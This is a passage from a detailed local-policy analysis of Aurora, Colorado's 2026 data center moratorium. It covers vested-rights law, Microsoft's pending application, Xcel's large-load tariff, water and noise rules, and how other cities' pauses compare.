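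The Colorado Supreme Court ruled for the county. The majority held that the six-month limit applied to moratoria imposed without a public hearing, and that the state's land use law otherwise implied a power to pause development for a reasonable time. Aurora's code cites the same land use law as one source of the city's authority. The family did not claim a taking, so the court did not decide whether a ten-month moratorium could be one. It noted that takings law limits the length and terms of a moratorium.

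The text of the Pitkin moratorium set no end date. It was to stay in effect "until formally terminated by the Board of County Commissioners." Justice Eid objected in her dissent that nothing prevented it from lasting twenty or thirty months. The majority upheld the moratorium anyway, so an indefinite moratorium is not automatically illegal in Colorado.

But Pitkin County had a state deadline and a published schedule, and the majority said it was approving a power to impose a pause "of limited duration." Aurora had only its own schedule for writing rules, which it had already missed. Doering writes that in a 2016 case over a five-year moratorium in Fort Collins, the state's high court contrasted the five years with the ten months in *Droste* and concluded that five years was not a true "temporary time-out." That case was about whether state oil and gas law overrode the city's rules, so it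 bears only indirectly on takings.

If a developer had sued during an indefinite moratorium, Aurora would have had no end date to show the judge. The ten-month term that the council adopted in November avoids most of this problem. It is about as long as the pause in *Droste* and ends before the one-year mark, though repeated extensions would bring the problem back.

According to Doering, a city can suspend an ordinance only by passing another ordinance, because a resolution skips procedures that protect the people affected. Aurora allows data centers in some zones by ordinance. Sentinel Colorado reported that the failed August resolution contained the pause itself. If so, a developer might have been able to overturn it had it passed.

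### The November moratorium and the relocation rule

The November 23 moratorium covers new data centers "across most of the city," according to The Denver Focal's *Aurora Council Weighs 750-Foot Buffer for Data Centers as Microsoft Project Looms* (2026), so some areas are apparently exempt. Harford reported on December 1 that Microsoft is going ahead with its project despite the moratorium, which evidently does not cover every application filed before it.

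Exempting earlier applications from a moratorium would fit both state law and Aurora's past practice. When the city changed its development code in 2019, applications that planning staff had already accepted as complete stayed under the old code, and all others had to meet the new one.

Sentinel Colorado listed a "Trident relocation rule" for a vote in November. The relocation rule probably dealt with the problem that led Vantage to request a delay in October, since the filing rule protects an application only for its own parcel.

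Most plausibly, the rule would let Vantage apply for a replacement site during the moratorium. An exempt area farther from homes would allow this and explain why the pause covers only most of the city. Sentinel Colorado tagged the story with Powhaton Road, which runs east of the Trident site, so the replacement may have been planned there. A rule that forced Vantage to move is less likely, because it would have risked the lawsuit that a voluntary move avoided.

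Amy Wiles seems to want a similar arrangement for Microsoft. She told The Denver Focal that she hoped the city could "maybe find them a little bit of space" farther from the Windler neighborhood.

### Microsoft's application

Microsoft filed its application in October, revised it on November 20 and also filed a plan to subdivide the land, which it owns, according to The Denver Focal. A city letter set the start of the review for November 23, hours before the council voted.

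The October filing makes it less likely that Microsoft rushed to apply before the November 23 vote, though neighbors found the timing suspicious. Microsoft keeps the rules in force in October if its application was substantially complete then, or those in force on November 20 if only the revision made it complete. The legal result is the same because both dates precede the vote. The city could object only if the application was still missing something important on November 23, and staff would not normally start reviewing an application in that state.

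The moratorium therefore almost certainly does not stop the project. The 750-foot setback from residential land that the council was due to consider on December 7 would not stop it either, unless the city could justify applying the setback under the health and safety exception.

Microsoft might be able to claim an earlier date. In March 2022 the planning commission voted 6–0 to change a 716-acre master plan to make room for a data center on the east side of E-470, just north of 56th Avenue, according to the City of Aurora's *Summary of Planning and Zoning Commission Votes* (2022). The record does not name the company, but the location matches Microsoft's site. If this is the same project, Microsoft could argue that the 2022 application was the first stage of its review. The city could answer that a different applicant filed it and that a master plan is too general to count. Microsoft has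 little need for the argument, since its 2026 filing came before the moratorium.

The 2022 record also shows that the land is in Subarea C and that its zoning permitted a data center. City staff can approve the site plan without a public hearing unless the code has changed since 2024 or Microsoft asks for major exceptions.

A vested right under the state statute requires approval after notice and a public hearing. If staff approve the plan without a hearing, Microsoft may get its approval quickly but lack the statute's protection against later changes. It would then have to rely on the common law, which protects owners who have taken substantial steps. A cautious company might therefore prefer to ask for a hearing, even if angry neighbors attend.

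### How large the Microsoft project is

On November 29, the Denver Focal described a data center of about 385,000 square feet. Eight days later, it gave the size as 1.5 million square feet, citing plans Microsoft had submitted to the city.

Both figures could be right. Four buildings of 385,000 square feet would total 1.54 million, so the smaller figure may describe one building and the larger a whole campus. Cleanview's *Microsoft Aurora Data Center*, an entry in a directory of planned projects, lists a 260-acre site. A single building of 385,000 square feet would cover at most about 3% of that, leaving room for more. But this explanation is only inferred from the arithmetic, and Microsoft may also have changed its plans or reported the size in different ways.

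Dan Bergander of Join Unite, the residents' group, had the same suspicion. "Is this just the first building of five buildings?" he asked.

The filing rule protects only the plan Microsoft submitted. If its site plan covers all 1.5 million square feet, the old rules probably apply to the whole campus. If it covers one building and only mentions future phases, Microsoft may have to file again for the rest, and the moratorium or the new rules could apply to those buildings. Microsoft would probably argue that the later phases are part of a process it had already started. The neighbors may therefore have their best chance of limiting the project in its later phases.

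### An application filed the day after the vote

A developer who filed on November 24 would be in a much weaker position than Microsoft. If the moratorium was already in effect, it would be one of the rules in force on the filing date, so the statute that helps Microsoft would support applying the moratorium to the new project. The developer could still claim a taking, but a ten-month citywide pause would be hard to challenge on that ground.

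The date the moratorium took effect matters because the statute refers to laws "in effect" rather than laws a council has passed. Ordinances often take effect days or weeks after the final vote unless the council declares an emergency. During such a gap, a developer with a complete application ready could still have filed in time. The Denver Focal wrote that Microsoft's application slipped in "just before the moratorium took effect," which suggests there was little or no gap.

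A developer who waits until the moratorium expires will have to follow whatever rules Aurora has adopted by then. If the council has not adopted new rules, the old ones will still apply, and a complete application filed on the first day after the moratorium will remain subject to them even if the council changes the rules later.

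## What the neighbors fear and what the city controls

New city council rules can address only some of the harms residents raised, because Aurora shares authority over data centers with state agencies.

| Harm | Main cause | Who regulates it | What Aurora can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher electricity bills | New power plants and lines | Public Utilities Commission | Argue its case before the commission |
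| Water use | Evaporative cooling and landscaping | The city | Refuse or limit projects that use a lot of water |
| Noise | Fans, chillers and generators | The state and the city | Set noise limits and distances from homes |
| Diesel exhaust | Backup generators | State air regulators | Keep generators farther from homes |

### Electricity bills

Under traditional rates, a utility's customers pay for new power plants and transmission lines through their bills, along with a return on the utility's investment. A data center can raise its neighbors' bills if the utility builds plants or lines to serve it and spreads the cost across all customers.

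Xcel expects very large customers to make up two-thirds of its new electricity demand in Colorado, according to The Colorado Sun (2026). Xcel says it will need 950 megawatts of new generation over five years to serve them. QTS alone plans to draw up to 200 megawatts at its Colorado data centers.

Households could lose even more if Xcel builds for data centers that never open. Over six months in 2024 and 2025, seven prospective data center customers withdrew requests for 4,000 megawatts, while more than a dozen new ones asked for 3,500. Xcel wanted permission to add up to 14,000 megawatts of power plants for $22 billion. The Colorado Public Utilities Commission approved only about 6,000 and added protections for ratepayers against the risks of building for large new customers.

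### Do data centers pay their own way?

Nathan Steele of Xcel said that data centers do not raise electricity rates and that they "pay their own way" (Harford, *Arapahoe County leaders tour data centers amid community pushback, regulations*, September 30, 2026).

Xcel representative Hollie Velasquez Horvath told the June town hall that data centers pay for their own distribution systems and any transmission infrastructure they need, according to Sentinel Colorado's *Aurora considers targeted regulations for new data centers amidst growing concerns*. But the article's account of her remarks doesn't mention power plants, which are a large part of the cost of serving a data center.

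Xcel also told the newspaper that its recent requests for rate increases came partly from rising demand, "even excluding data centers." If rising demand from other customers raises rates, rising demand from data centers should too, unless Xcel charges data centers separately for the power plants they require.

In April 2026 Xcel proposed to do that, on the commission's orders. Its "large load tariff," a special set of rates and contract terms, would apply to new or expanding customers that need at least 50 megawatts. Trident, at somewhat under 200 megawatts by the rough estimate above, would have qualified easily. The main terms are:

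- The data center pays for all the new generation it requires and for the lines that connect it to the grid.
- It signs a contract for at least 15 years and pays for at least 80% of the power in it, even if it uses less.
- If it leaves early, it owes the minimum monthly bills for the rest of the contract.
- It puts up about $600,000 at the start for a deposit and studies, which should discourage speculative requests.

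A data center that contracted for 200 megawatts but used only 100 would still pay for 160. That is much better for other customers than if it paid only for what it used, though Xcel might still have to recover some of the remaining cost from them.

When Xcel filed the plan, the company and consumer advocates warned that without it, data centers' demand could raise the average household's bill, according to The Denver Gazette's *Xcel moves to block data centers from sticking families with higher power*. In its announcement, reprinted in tED Magazine's *Xcel Energy Proposes Tariff for Colorada Data Centers*, Xcel said the tariff would make large customers "pay their own way."

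The tariff was apparently still pending when Steele spoke. The commission had suspended it for 120 days in April, and the *LLT Public Comment Toolkit* (2026) still offered guidance on commenting on it in October. His claim therefore fits the rules Xcel has proposed better than the ones it had been operating under.

Consumer advocates cautiously favor the proposal. Joseph Pereira, who directs the state's Office of the Utility Consumer Advocate, called it "a good framework." Danny Katz of the consumer group CoPIRG told The Colorado Sun, "Now it is time for the PUC to check Xcel's math."

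The Colorado Public Utilities Commission's *Interim Commission Decision Establishing Parties* (2026) records that the commission granted part of Xcel's request to keep information in the case confidential, so outsiders will have trouble checking all of it.

Xcel's latest request for a general rate increase is also weak evidence for either side, because the company filed it in November 2025, before most of the new data center demand had arrived. Xcel asked for another $356 million a year, or about $9.94 a month for an average household, according to Colorado's *Public Utilities Commission (PUC) Newsletter*. A proposed settlement would cut that to $6.13 a month, the Miami Herald reported, though Pereira's office opposed it. The commission's summary doesn't show how much of the increase, if any, comes from data centers.

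Xcel also has a financial interest in this growth because it earns a return on what it builds. The company, which operates in several states, plans to invest $60 billion from 2026 to 2030. It could invest another $10 billion, including in power plants and transmission for data centers, according to Walton (2026) in *Xcel Energy on track for 3% retail sales growth this year*.

Data centers could also lower other customers' bills. Much of a grid's cost is fixed, so a large new customer that pays its own costs and part of the shared ones leaves less for everyone else to pay. Montalbano warns in *Xcel Energy Proposes Large-Load Tariff for Data Centers* that overly strict terms would lead data centers to bypass Colorado's grid, and that ratepayers could then pay more. That is possible, but the benefit depends on data centers covering their own costs first.

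Aurora's council has no vote on any of this, but a city can join the case as a party, as Denver and Boulder did. Aurora was not on the commission's list of parties in June, even though the largest data center campus in Xcel's Colorado territory was under construction there.

### The two state bills

Colorado's legislature considered two competing approaches to data centers in 2026, and both bills failed.

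House Bill 1030 would have exempted data center builders from sales and use taxes for 20 to 30 years. Its sponsors argued that Colorado was losing jobs to other states. According to The Colorado Sun, legislative staff estimated that the exemption would cost the state at least $29 million a year and that the lost revenue would trigger a $106 million cut in the first year to tax credits for people with low incomes. To qualify, a developer would have had to invest at least $250 million but create only ten permanent jobs, the Federation of American Scientists noted. The bill also tied the tax break to investment in the electric system.

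Colorado already had data centers under construction without such an exemption, which weakened the case for it. Cities could also offer their own incentives, and Aurora had approved a rebate of 40% to 60% of QTS's sales and use taxes, capped at about $19 million. QTS's property taxes on the Aurora site came to $4.55 million this year.

Senate Bill 102, which offered no tax breaks, would have required new data centers to secure renewable power, barred utilities from attracting them with discounted rates, and stated that their demand should not raise rates for average consumers. It would also have made large data centers report their annual water use to the state.

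Senator Cathy Kipp, the bill's sponsor, postponed it on March 18 after six hours of testimony. Cole reports in *As Drought Deepens, Colorado Still Has No Rules* that she cited an unresolved cost estimate and opposition from construction unions, which argued that the rules would push projects to Wyoming. She planned to return with amendments, but the bill did not pass.

The failure of SB 102 made the tariff case more important. After legislators postponed action, advocacy groups asked to join the case to seek stronger protection for households, according to Earthjustice's *Public Interest Groups Seek Intervention in Xcel Energy Data Center Tariff Proceeding*. The tariff covers much of what SB 102 proposed on utility bills, but it lets data centers buy clean power rather than requiring them to.

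### Water

Aurora has much more control over water, and residents had good reason to worry about it in 2026. In early April, the council imposed drought restrictions that limited lawn watering to two days a week, according to Axios' *"Smart" water* (2026). Cole reports that Colorado's snowpack ranked 45th in 46 years of records.

Data centers are a small part of Aurora's current water problem. The city's average data center uses about 500,000 gallons a month, Sentinel Colorado reported, roughly the indoor use of 330 people. An average golf course uses that much in half a day. Most of the data centers' water goes to landscaping, so Wiles considered dropping the city's landscaping requirements for them.

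These averages come from existing data centers, though, and one large campus with a different cooling system could use much more than all nine combined. The nine account for 0.3% of the city's demand, which puts the total at about 18 billion gallons a year. At the average of 1.8 liters per kilowatt-hour that the Federation of American Scientists assumes, a 200-megawatt campus running at full capacity would use about 830 million gallons a year, or nearly 5% of Aurora's demand.

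Some facilities could use more than that. CBS News' *Data centers for AI use huge amounts of electricity, water* cites an estimate of up to 5 million gallons a day for a large data center. That would be about a tenth of Aurora's demand.

Aurora already had rules for large water users before the moratorium debate. The city created a tiered system in 2023 and added it to its code in 2025, Cole reports. Staff review how much water a project would use and how much of it would evaporate, and projects above certain limits can't go ahead without conservation measures. The AI Now Institute's *Establish Application Process for Large-Quantity Water Users*, a guide for local governments, cites Aurora's limits as a strong example.

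Denver has no such limits. Its water utility requires only that cooling water be recycled at least once before discharge. The first phase of CoreSite's new Denver campus is expected to use about 235,000 gallons a day, roughly fourteen times as much as the average Aurora data center. A Denver Water spokesman said the utility does not know how much of that would evaporate.

In late August, Aurora's council members advanced rules on data centers' water use and location but remained divided over setbacks, according to Harford's *Aurora lawmakers advance rules on data center water use* (2026). In mid-September the council banned evaporative cooling at future data centers, according to Sentinel Colorado's *Aurora bans evaporative cooling at future data centers* (2026). The ban mostly confirmed Aurora Water's existing practice, which Marshall Brown had described at the June town hall. By the time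 of the canceled October meeting, the main unfinished rule was about distance from homes.

The city can probably limit data centers' water use more by refusing projects than by charging for water. Aurora Water lists a basic commercial rate of $6.74 per 1,000 gallons, with a higher rate once a customer exceeds its yearly allocation. At the basic rate, the average data center's water would cost about $3,400 a month, which is too little compared with the price of its computers to influence how a company designs the building.

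### The price of saving water

Evaporative cooling uses relatively little electricity because water absorbs a lot of heat as it evaporates and the system mainly needs pumps and fans.

The two QTS data centers in Aurora use closed-loop cooling systems that hold a combined 300,000 gallons of water. Because these systems don't rely on evaporation, fans have to push the heat into the outside air. On hot days they usually need help from chillers, which work like large air conditioners and use a lot of electricity. Michael Grassmick, a QTS vice president, told the June town hall that the less water a data center uses, the more energy it needs.

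If closed-loop cooling added 10% to the demand of a 200-megawatt campus, Xcel would have to supply another 20 megawatts, about as much electricity as 21,000 Colorado households use. The actual increase depends on the design and the weather.

Aurora's ban still makes sense for a dry city that controls its water supply and can't easily expand it. But the ban shifts part of the burden to the electric grid, which the city has little control over. It could also lead to more outdoor fans and chillers, which are among the main sources of noise.

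### Constant and low-frequency noise

A data center's cooling equipment runs day and night, so noise that would be tolerable from a passing truck can be much worse. The Daily Herald reported that residents near a CyrusOne data center in Aurora, Illinois, have complained about noise.

Aurora's noise limits for businesses vary by zone and time of day. Batchelor said the city measures a data center's noise if someone complains. Enforcement therefore depends largely on neighbors, who can complain about the noise only after the equipment is running.

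Colorado's noise limits use dB(A), the usual scale for measuring noise, which gives less weight to low frequencies because people hear them less well. The Federation of American Scientists says this scale under-reports data centers' low-frequency noise by more than 10 decibels. Another scale, dB(C), counts most of that noise.

The dB(A) and dB(C) readings for a deep hum can differ widely. A pure tone of 63 hertz at 65 decibels would measure about 39 dB(A), roughly the level of a quiet room, but about 64 dB(C). Weld County, north of Aurora, has added a limit of 65 dB(C) at the property line, which this hum would also narrowly meet. The Federation of American Scientists says it is unclear whether that limit is appropriate.

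The federation wants the state to study the effects of data center noise on nearby homes, schools and livestock. It expects a final report within two years of funding. Even if the state paid for the study immediately, the results could arrive more than a year after Aurora's moratorium expires in September 2027.

The council can set a limit without waiting for that study. According to The Denver Focal, the moratorium gave it time to consider low-frequency noise standards and limits on vibration. Because the science is unsettled, a limit might be stricter than necessary, but one in dB(A) alone could miss the hum that worries residents most.

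### Exhaust from backup generators

Data centers keep diesel generators for power outages. Their exhaust can contribute to asthma and other breathing problems, CBS News reported. Operators also have to test the generators regularly, so neighbors breathe some exhaust even in a year without outages.

A large campus needs many backup generators. It would take 80 of them to supply 200 megawatts at 2.5 megawatts each, a common size. If the operator tested each generator for an hour a month, each would run for only 12 hours a year, but testing them one at a time would mean a generator was running for 80 hours a month. In a long outage, most of them could run at once.

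Annual totals can therefore make the exhaust look minor even when the air is much worse for short periods. The state regulates these emissions and requires permits for the generators. Grassmick said QTS has to report each use and faces limits on how often and how long it can run them.

But reports of running time don't show what people nearby are breathing. The Federation of American Scientists recommends continuous air monitoring at data centers of 10 megawatts or more within three miles of homes, schools or farms. State regulators already have to monitor the air at the edge of oil and gas sites.

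Aurora can't replace the state's air permits with its own, but it can decide how far generators must be from homes. If a data center needs case-by-case approval, the council might also ask the operator to test the generators at certain hours and avoid days with poor air quality.

### The setback proposal

The setback on the council's December 7 agenda would ban data centers within 750 feet of land zoned residential and make them a conditional use from there out to half a mile.

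Wiles called it "a good compromise." She wanted to measure from residentially zoned land, not just existing homes, because otherwise someone could build a house close to a data center after it opened. This would protect future residents, as well as protecting the data center from complaints by people who moved in later. It wouldn't help if the city later rezoned nearby land for housing, unless the council also restricted homes near existing data centers.

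The proposed ban covers a greater distance than the 500 feet that Tempe, Arizona, requires, but much less than the half-mile minimum that the AI Now Institute's *Establish Setback Requirements* recommends. In Aurora, Illinois, an alderman tried and failed to require a half-mile setback for the equipment. The zoning administrator had pointed out that the city's rules already left few places to build. Aurora, Colorado, has more open land, so a long setback would be less likely to keep data centers out entirely.

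If Trident's 108-acre lot were a square with residential zoning along one side, each side would be about 2,170 feet long. The proposal's 750-foot ban would still leave about 70 acres, more than enough for two buildings covering around ten. But the whole lot would be within half a mile of the residential land, so Vantage would have needed the council's approval under the proposal.

For a project like that, the hearing could matter more than the 750-foot distance requirement, because it would give neighbors notice and let council members ask about generators and noise before deciding. This example assumes the city measures from the buildings. If it measured from the edge of the lot, a data center could not be built on a lot next to residential land.

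### How much quieter is half a mile?

Sound from a single point spreads out over a larger and larger area, so it falls by about 6 decibels each time the distance doubles. The drop between two distances is 20 times the base-10 logarithm of their ratio. Half a mile is 2,640 feet, or 3.52 times as far as 750 feet:

20 × log₁₀(2,640 ÷ 750) ≈ 10.9 decibels

Machine noise that measures 55 decibels at 750 feet would measure about 44 at half a mile, which most people would hear as roughly half as loud. Noise that is very loud at 750 feet could still be audible at half a mile.

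This simple model leaves out several things that matter for a data center:

- A data center isn't a single point. Noise from a long row of chillers can fall by only about 3 decibels per doubling when the listener is fairly close compared with the length of the row. If that held all the way to half a mile, the drop would be about 5.5 decibels instead of 11.
- Air absorbs high-pitched sound much more than low-pitched sound. With distance, what remains is increasingly the low hum, which also passes through walls more easily.
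- Wind can carry sound toward homes. On clear, calm nights, warmer air above the ground can bend it back down, often when people are trying to sleep.
- Walls, hills and soft ground can make the noise quieter than the model predicts.
- The same hum is more noticeable in a quiet neighborhood than beside a busy highway.

The calculation also gives only the difference in sound level between two distances. Whether 750 feet is enough depends on how loud the equipment is, and a fixed setback is the same for quiet and loud designs. To address this, the City of Aurora, Illinois, proposed requiring sound and vibration studies during permit review and again before a building can open.

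## Whether rules get written without a pause

The setback was one of two rules that the council ordered by name on August 10, and it had still not come to a vote in early December. In August, Curtis Gardner thought the city could write its rules while still taking applications, but Amy Wiles thought it needed a pause first. Aurora had no moratorium until November 23, so the months in between are a partial test of Gardner's approach.

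### The 35 days

Gardner's resolution gave the city manager, Jason Batchelor, 35 days, ending September 14. Harford (2026) reported in *Aurora lawmakers advance rules on data center water use and locations* that the council advanced rules on water use and on locations near neighborhoods in late August, and that a cooling ban was expected on the September 14 agenda. The council passed the cooling ban on schedule, but Sentinel Colorado reported that it stalled on setbacks because members disagreed about them.

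One of the two named rules arrived on time, but it was the easy one. Shonnie Cline, Aurora Water's deputy director, told the news site Rocky Mountain Voice that the utility already refused new facilities that relied on evaporative cooling.

| Rule | Progress by December 7, 2026 |
|---|---|
| Ban on evaporative cooling | Passed in mid-September |
| Setbacks from homes | Stalled in September, on the December 7 agenda |
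| Case-by-case approval near homes | Part of the same December proposal |
| Different standards by size | Members disagreed in August |
| Vibration and low-frequency noise limits | Still to come before the council |
| Ban on tax incentives | Advanced on November 9 |

Some of the delay on setbacks was probably procedural, because zoning code changes usually go through a planning commission before the council votes. The City of Lexington's *Data Centers in Lexington* (2026) describes the steps in Lexington, Kentucky, which is writing its own data center rules. Staff notify the public and make a recommendation, a committee reviews it, and the planning commission has 60 days from the start to send it to the council. A setback rule that followed those steps could easily miss a 35-day deadline even if everyone agreed on it. Sentinel Colorado tagged its August story with Aurora's planning commission,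 so the location rules may have been headed there.

That doesn't explain a delay of twelve weeks past the deadline. The members disagreed about distance itself, and the Trident project may have made agreement harder. The debate over a rule for future data centers had perhaps already become an argument about that one site by September 15, when Sentinel Colorado tagged its story with the project's name. Neighbors protested at city hall two weeks later.

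The same members would have been just as divided over this during a moratorium, but the delay would have harmed residents less. Wiles's pause would have kept the city from accepting the application Microsoft filed in October.

The rules might not have applied to Microsoft even if the city had finished them on time. Gardner's resolution called for setbacks only in certain areas, such as mixed-use developments, and Microsoft's land may not have been in one of them. The December proposal applies near any land zoned for homes. In August, Wiles told The Center Square that she wanted larger setbacks but added, "I don't believe that will happen." By December she was defending a 750-foot setback as a compromise. The rule was delayed and also became stricter, probably more because of the fight over Trident than because of any research.

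The noise rules have moved most slowly. Gardner's resolution did not order any, but it let Batchelor recommend rules beyond the two it named. In late November, The Denver Focal expected the council to consider how developers disclose and offset their energy and water use, and what benefits they should offer the community. Much of this had been on Wiles's list in August. City leaders had announced no timetable.

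### The ban on tax incentives

The council moved faster on tax incentives for data centers. On November 9, the same night it rejected a moratorium again, it advanced a ban on them, leaving one step before final adoption.

The incentives at issue are mostly rebates of sales and use taxes. Sales tax applies to goods bought in the city, and use tax applies to goods bought elsewhere and brought in. A data center buys many expensive servers and replaces them every few years, so a rebate like the one Aurora gave QTS can be worth millions of dollars.

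Alison Coombs objected that the council already votes on every such incentive. She was right that a ban would give members no new power. If the ban is an ordinary ordinance, a later council could also repeal it and then approve a rebate.

A ban on rebates changes how a council bargains. A council that decides case by case may face a company that has already picked a site and says it will leave unless it gets a rebate. With a ban, members can point to the rule and decline, but they also give up something they could trade. Aurora probably can't apply its new setback to Microsoft, and Wiles hopes the company will move farther from homes anyway. A rebate tied to a different site is one of the few things the city could offer.

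Developers could still find incentives nearby. In August, Douglas County, south of Aurora, approved a $19 million tax rebate for a data center under construction in Parker, according to Axios' *Colorado communities split on data center boom* (2026).

The incentive ban is decent evidence for Gardner's side, because it advanced while the city was still taking applications. It also needed no sound measurements or zoning maps, and the council could act as soon as enough members supported it.

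### Places that paused first

Aurora, Illinois, is the case that most favors Wiles. Its council voted 10–1 in September 2025 for a 180-day pause on data centers and warehouses, according to The Real Deal (2025), a real estate publication. The city had no rules specific to data centers and classified them as warehouses.

Four senior officials covering development, zoning, sustainability and law led the work. They had three months to report to two council committees. On March 3, 2026, staff of the City of Aurora, Illinois (2026) presented a schedule that would just meet a March 24 deadline, and noted that any delay would force them to extend the moratorium by 30 days. They invoked the extension as a precaution, but the council passed all four ordinances on March 24, according to the City of Aurora's *City Council Approves Regulations on Data Centers* (2026).

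The resulting rules in Aurora, Illinois, cover nearly everything Wiles asked for and a good deal more. Every new data center now needs a public hearing and council approval. The city also lists day and night noise limits, vibration limits with continuous monitoring, a ban on evaporative cooling, and yearly reports on energy and water. Operators can test only two backup generators at a time. Data centers can go only in zones for some kinds of manufacturing or for offices, research and light industry, according to the Daily Herald's *Aurora restricts where new data centers can be built*.

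Some of these rules clearly took technical work. A new data center must have on-site renewable power equal to 25% of its peak load, or batteries that can supply half that load for 15 minutes. For a 200-megawatt campus, that means 50 megawatts of renewables or 25 megawatt-hours of storage. Fifty megawatts of solar panels would take up a few hundred acres, far more than Trident's 108-acre lot, so most developers would presumably choose batteries. The city also allows other ways to comply if neither fits on the site.

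Unusually, the Illinois pause let a developer ask the city to process an application during the moratorium if the developer agreed to follow whatever rules the city eventually adopted. This removed the advantage of filing early while letting some work continue. A Colorado city would probably need the developer's written consent to do the same, because state law otherwise applies the rules in effect on the filing date.

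Charlotte, North Carolina, had a similar plan and has not finished writing its rules. Its council approved a 150-day pause on June 8, 2026, with 75 days for study and 75 for drafting, according to the City of Charlotte's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026). About three weeks into the drafting period, staff were briefing the council on an extension. On October 26, the night Aurora's council rejected a moratorium, Charlotte extended its own to as late as October 18, 2027. The pause could now last more than 16 months instead of five. The city has held six public sessions, convened a task force and commissioned a report on the effects of data centers, and it still plans to bring in a consultant to help with the policy language.

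Lexington passed its pause unanimously on June 9 and extended it 11–0 in October. Without waiting for a complete set of rules, the council also advanced a change that would remove data centers as a main permitted use in several zones, and gave it a second reading on October 22. A separate proposal for a special data center zone went to the planning commission.

According to Bhakta (2026), in *Denver Passes One Year Moratorium On Data Centers*, Denver's one-year pause covers new zoning permits and site development plans while the city writes rules on energy, water, noise and siting. CoreSite could finish the building it had under construction but not start two more planned for the same campus. *Colorado Moratoria* (2026), a dataset of local pauses, lists an alternative end date in Denver's bill, apparently to let the pause end early once the rules were ready. The main progress reported by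 late August was a working group that the legislation itself had created.

Larimer County's pause was initially set for only 30 days. Within two weeks, commissioners extended it to August 25 to give staff time to write rules, according to the county's *Data Center Regulations* (2026), and they have since extended it again.

| Place | Length | What it stops | Exemptions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
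| Aurora, Illinois | 180 days from September 25, 2025, plus an optional 30 | New data centers and warehouses, and expansions | Projects already filed, routine repairs, emergency government facilities | Four ordinances passed March 24, 2026 |
| Larimer County, Colorado | 30 days from January 27, 2026, now to February 2027 | New applications outside cities and towns | None listed | Extended twice |
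| Denver | One year from May 2026 | New zoning permits and site plans | CoreSite building under construction | Working group created |
| Charlotte | 150 days from June 8, 2026, now to October 18, 2027, at the latest | New applications | Projects already approved | Task force still at work |
| Lexington | From June 9, 2026, now to October 31, 2027 | Permits, development plans and zone changes | None listed | Interim zoning change advanced, data center zone under review |
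| Aurora, Colorado | November 23, 2026, through September 2027 | New data centers in most of the city | Evidently Microsoft's application | Setback due before the council December 7 |

Of the five places that paused before Aurora, Colorado, only the Illinois city is known to have finished a full set of rules, and it did so within a day of its original deadline. One reason may be that it could extend its pause only once, by 30 days, while Charlotte and Lexington could add a year. One success is thin evidence, but it suggests that a firm end date can help.

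### Places that went straight to rules

Other governments have written rules through their ordinary process. Weld County, Colorado, had no rules in its code defining or regulating data centers. Weld County (2026) announced that its commissioners had postponed a final vote from February to April to allow more study. They then approved the rules 4–1 after about three hours of public comment. The changes they asked for included proof of water and a letter from a utility agreeing to supply power, according to Weld County (2026).

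Bryan reports in *Longmont Approves Data Center Restrictions to Safeguard Power and Water* that Longmont's council voted 6–1 to limit each data center to 100 megawatts or 5% of the region's grid capacity, whichever is lower. This effectively bans hyperscale campuses. A single power limit is much quicker to write than a noise standard. Unlike Aurora, Longmont also has a say over power because it runs its own electric utility.

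Tucson, Arizona, has been much slower, working on its rules for longer than the whole Illinois moratorium. According to the City of Tucson's *Regulations for Large-Scale Data Centers* (2026), the mayor and council ordered rules for large data centers on August 6, 2025, and more than ten months later the planning commission was still due to consider them again after asking staff for more research.

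Columbus, Ohio, also chose to pursue data center rules without a pause. More than a dozen residents criticized that decision at a hearing in July, and many asked for a moratorium, according to WYSU's *Columbus City Council to pursue data center regulations instead of ban* (2026).

Governments can write rules without a pause, and a pause doesn't guarantee that they will finish. Drafting seems to take between several months and well over a year, with or without one. Gardner was right that a moratorium isn't necessary, but 35 days was far too optimistic for anything contentious. Wiles's six months would also have been tight.

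### Why the cities are hard to compare

None of this shows how much difference a pause makes, because cities that adopt one differ from cities that don't. The councils in Denver and Lexington were unanimous, and the one in Illinois was nearly so. A council that agrees on a pause probably agrees on much of what should follow. The council in Aurora, Colorado, split 5–5. Even if it had passed a moratorium in August by a single vote, five members would still have opposed Wiles's rules.

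Aurora also had more at stake than Denver or San Marcos, Texas, with five data centers in development and Colorado's only hyperscale campus. When Denver officials proposed their pause in February, they knew of no planned data centers in the city beyond later phases of CoreSite's campus (The Denver Gazette, 2026). San Marcos went further, voting 4–3 to zone data centers out of the city, but it had no projects proposed within its limits (Ma, 2026, *San Marcos becomes the first Texas city to ban data centers*).

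Aurora also started with more rules, which limited where data centers could go and how much water they could use. Denver7 reported in May that, according to Denver officials, 71% of Colorado cities had no specific data center regulations. A city with no such rules has more to write and a stronger reason to stop applications while it writes them.

A better comparison would be between closely divided councils where a pause barely passed and those where it barely failed. Aurora in August would belong in the second group. Aurora's own record before and after November 23 is of limited use. The setback reached the agenda two weeks after the moratorium passed, but members had been arguing about setbacks since August, and in those same weeks Vantage withdrew and Microsoft's plans became public.

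### Whether a pause drives investment away

Several of the August opponents worried about driving business away. When New York's legislature passed a one-year moratorium in June 2026, industry representatives were likewise concerned that developers would take it as a sign they were not welcome in the state, according to the Rockefeller Institute (2026), a policy research organization.

Some people who favor restrictions agree that developers move. The AI Now Institute's *Bans and Moratoriums*, part of its guide for local governments, warns that developers may take their proposals to neighboring places with weaker protections. The Colorado Sun compares data center construction in the West to a balloon that bulges elsewhere when squeezed in one place. If that is right, the region would lose little from a pause in Aurora, though the city could lose a good deal, and some of the burden on people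 living near data centers would shift to people elsewhere.

The direct evidence is mixed. Denver's pause held up two CoreSite buildings, a real drawback, though CoreSite may still build them later. In Aurora, months of public argument about a moratorium did not deter Microsoft, which went ahead with its project after the November vote, as Harford reported. But Microsoft already owned its land, and the threat of a moratorium is a good reason to file quickly, so its application is weak evidence of how a company still choosing between Aurora and another city would react.

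The trade publication Construction Owners reported that data center construction in Colorado was continuing at a steady pace even without long-term state tax incentives. That is some reassurance about the incentive ban, but much weaker evidence about moratoriums, because the report dates from when Denver was still considering its pause.

Investors' expectations about what follows a pause may matter more than the pause itself. Groton, Connecticut, adopted a one-year moratorium and later banned data centers larger than 12,500 square feet, according to the AI Now Institute. Aurora, Illinois, continued to allow data centers under strict conditions. Developers can't yet tell which example Aurora, Colorado, will follow. Finishing the rules early would probably reassure investors more than ending the moratorium early without them.

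Exemptions can also limit the harm a moratorium does. Maine's governor, Janet Mills, vetoed a statewide moratorium in April because it did not exempt a project already under way at a former mill in Jay. She said she would have signed it with that exemption, according to the Rockefeller Institute.

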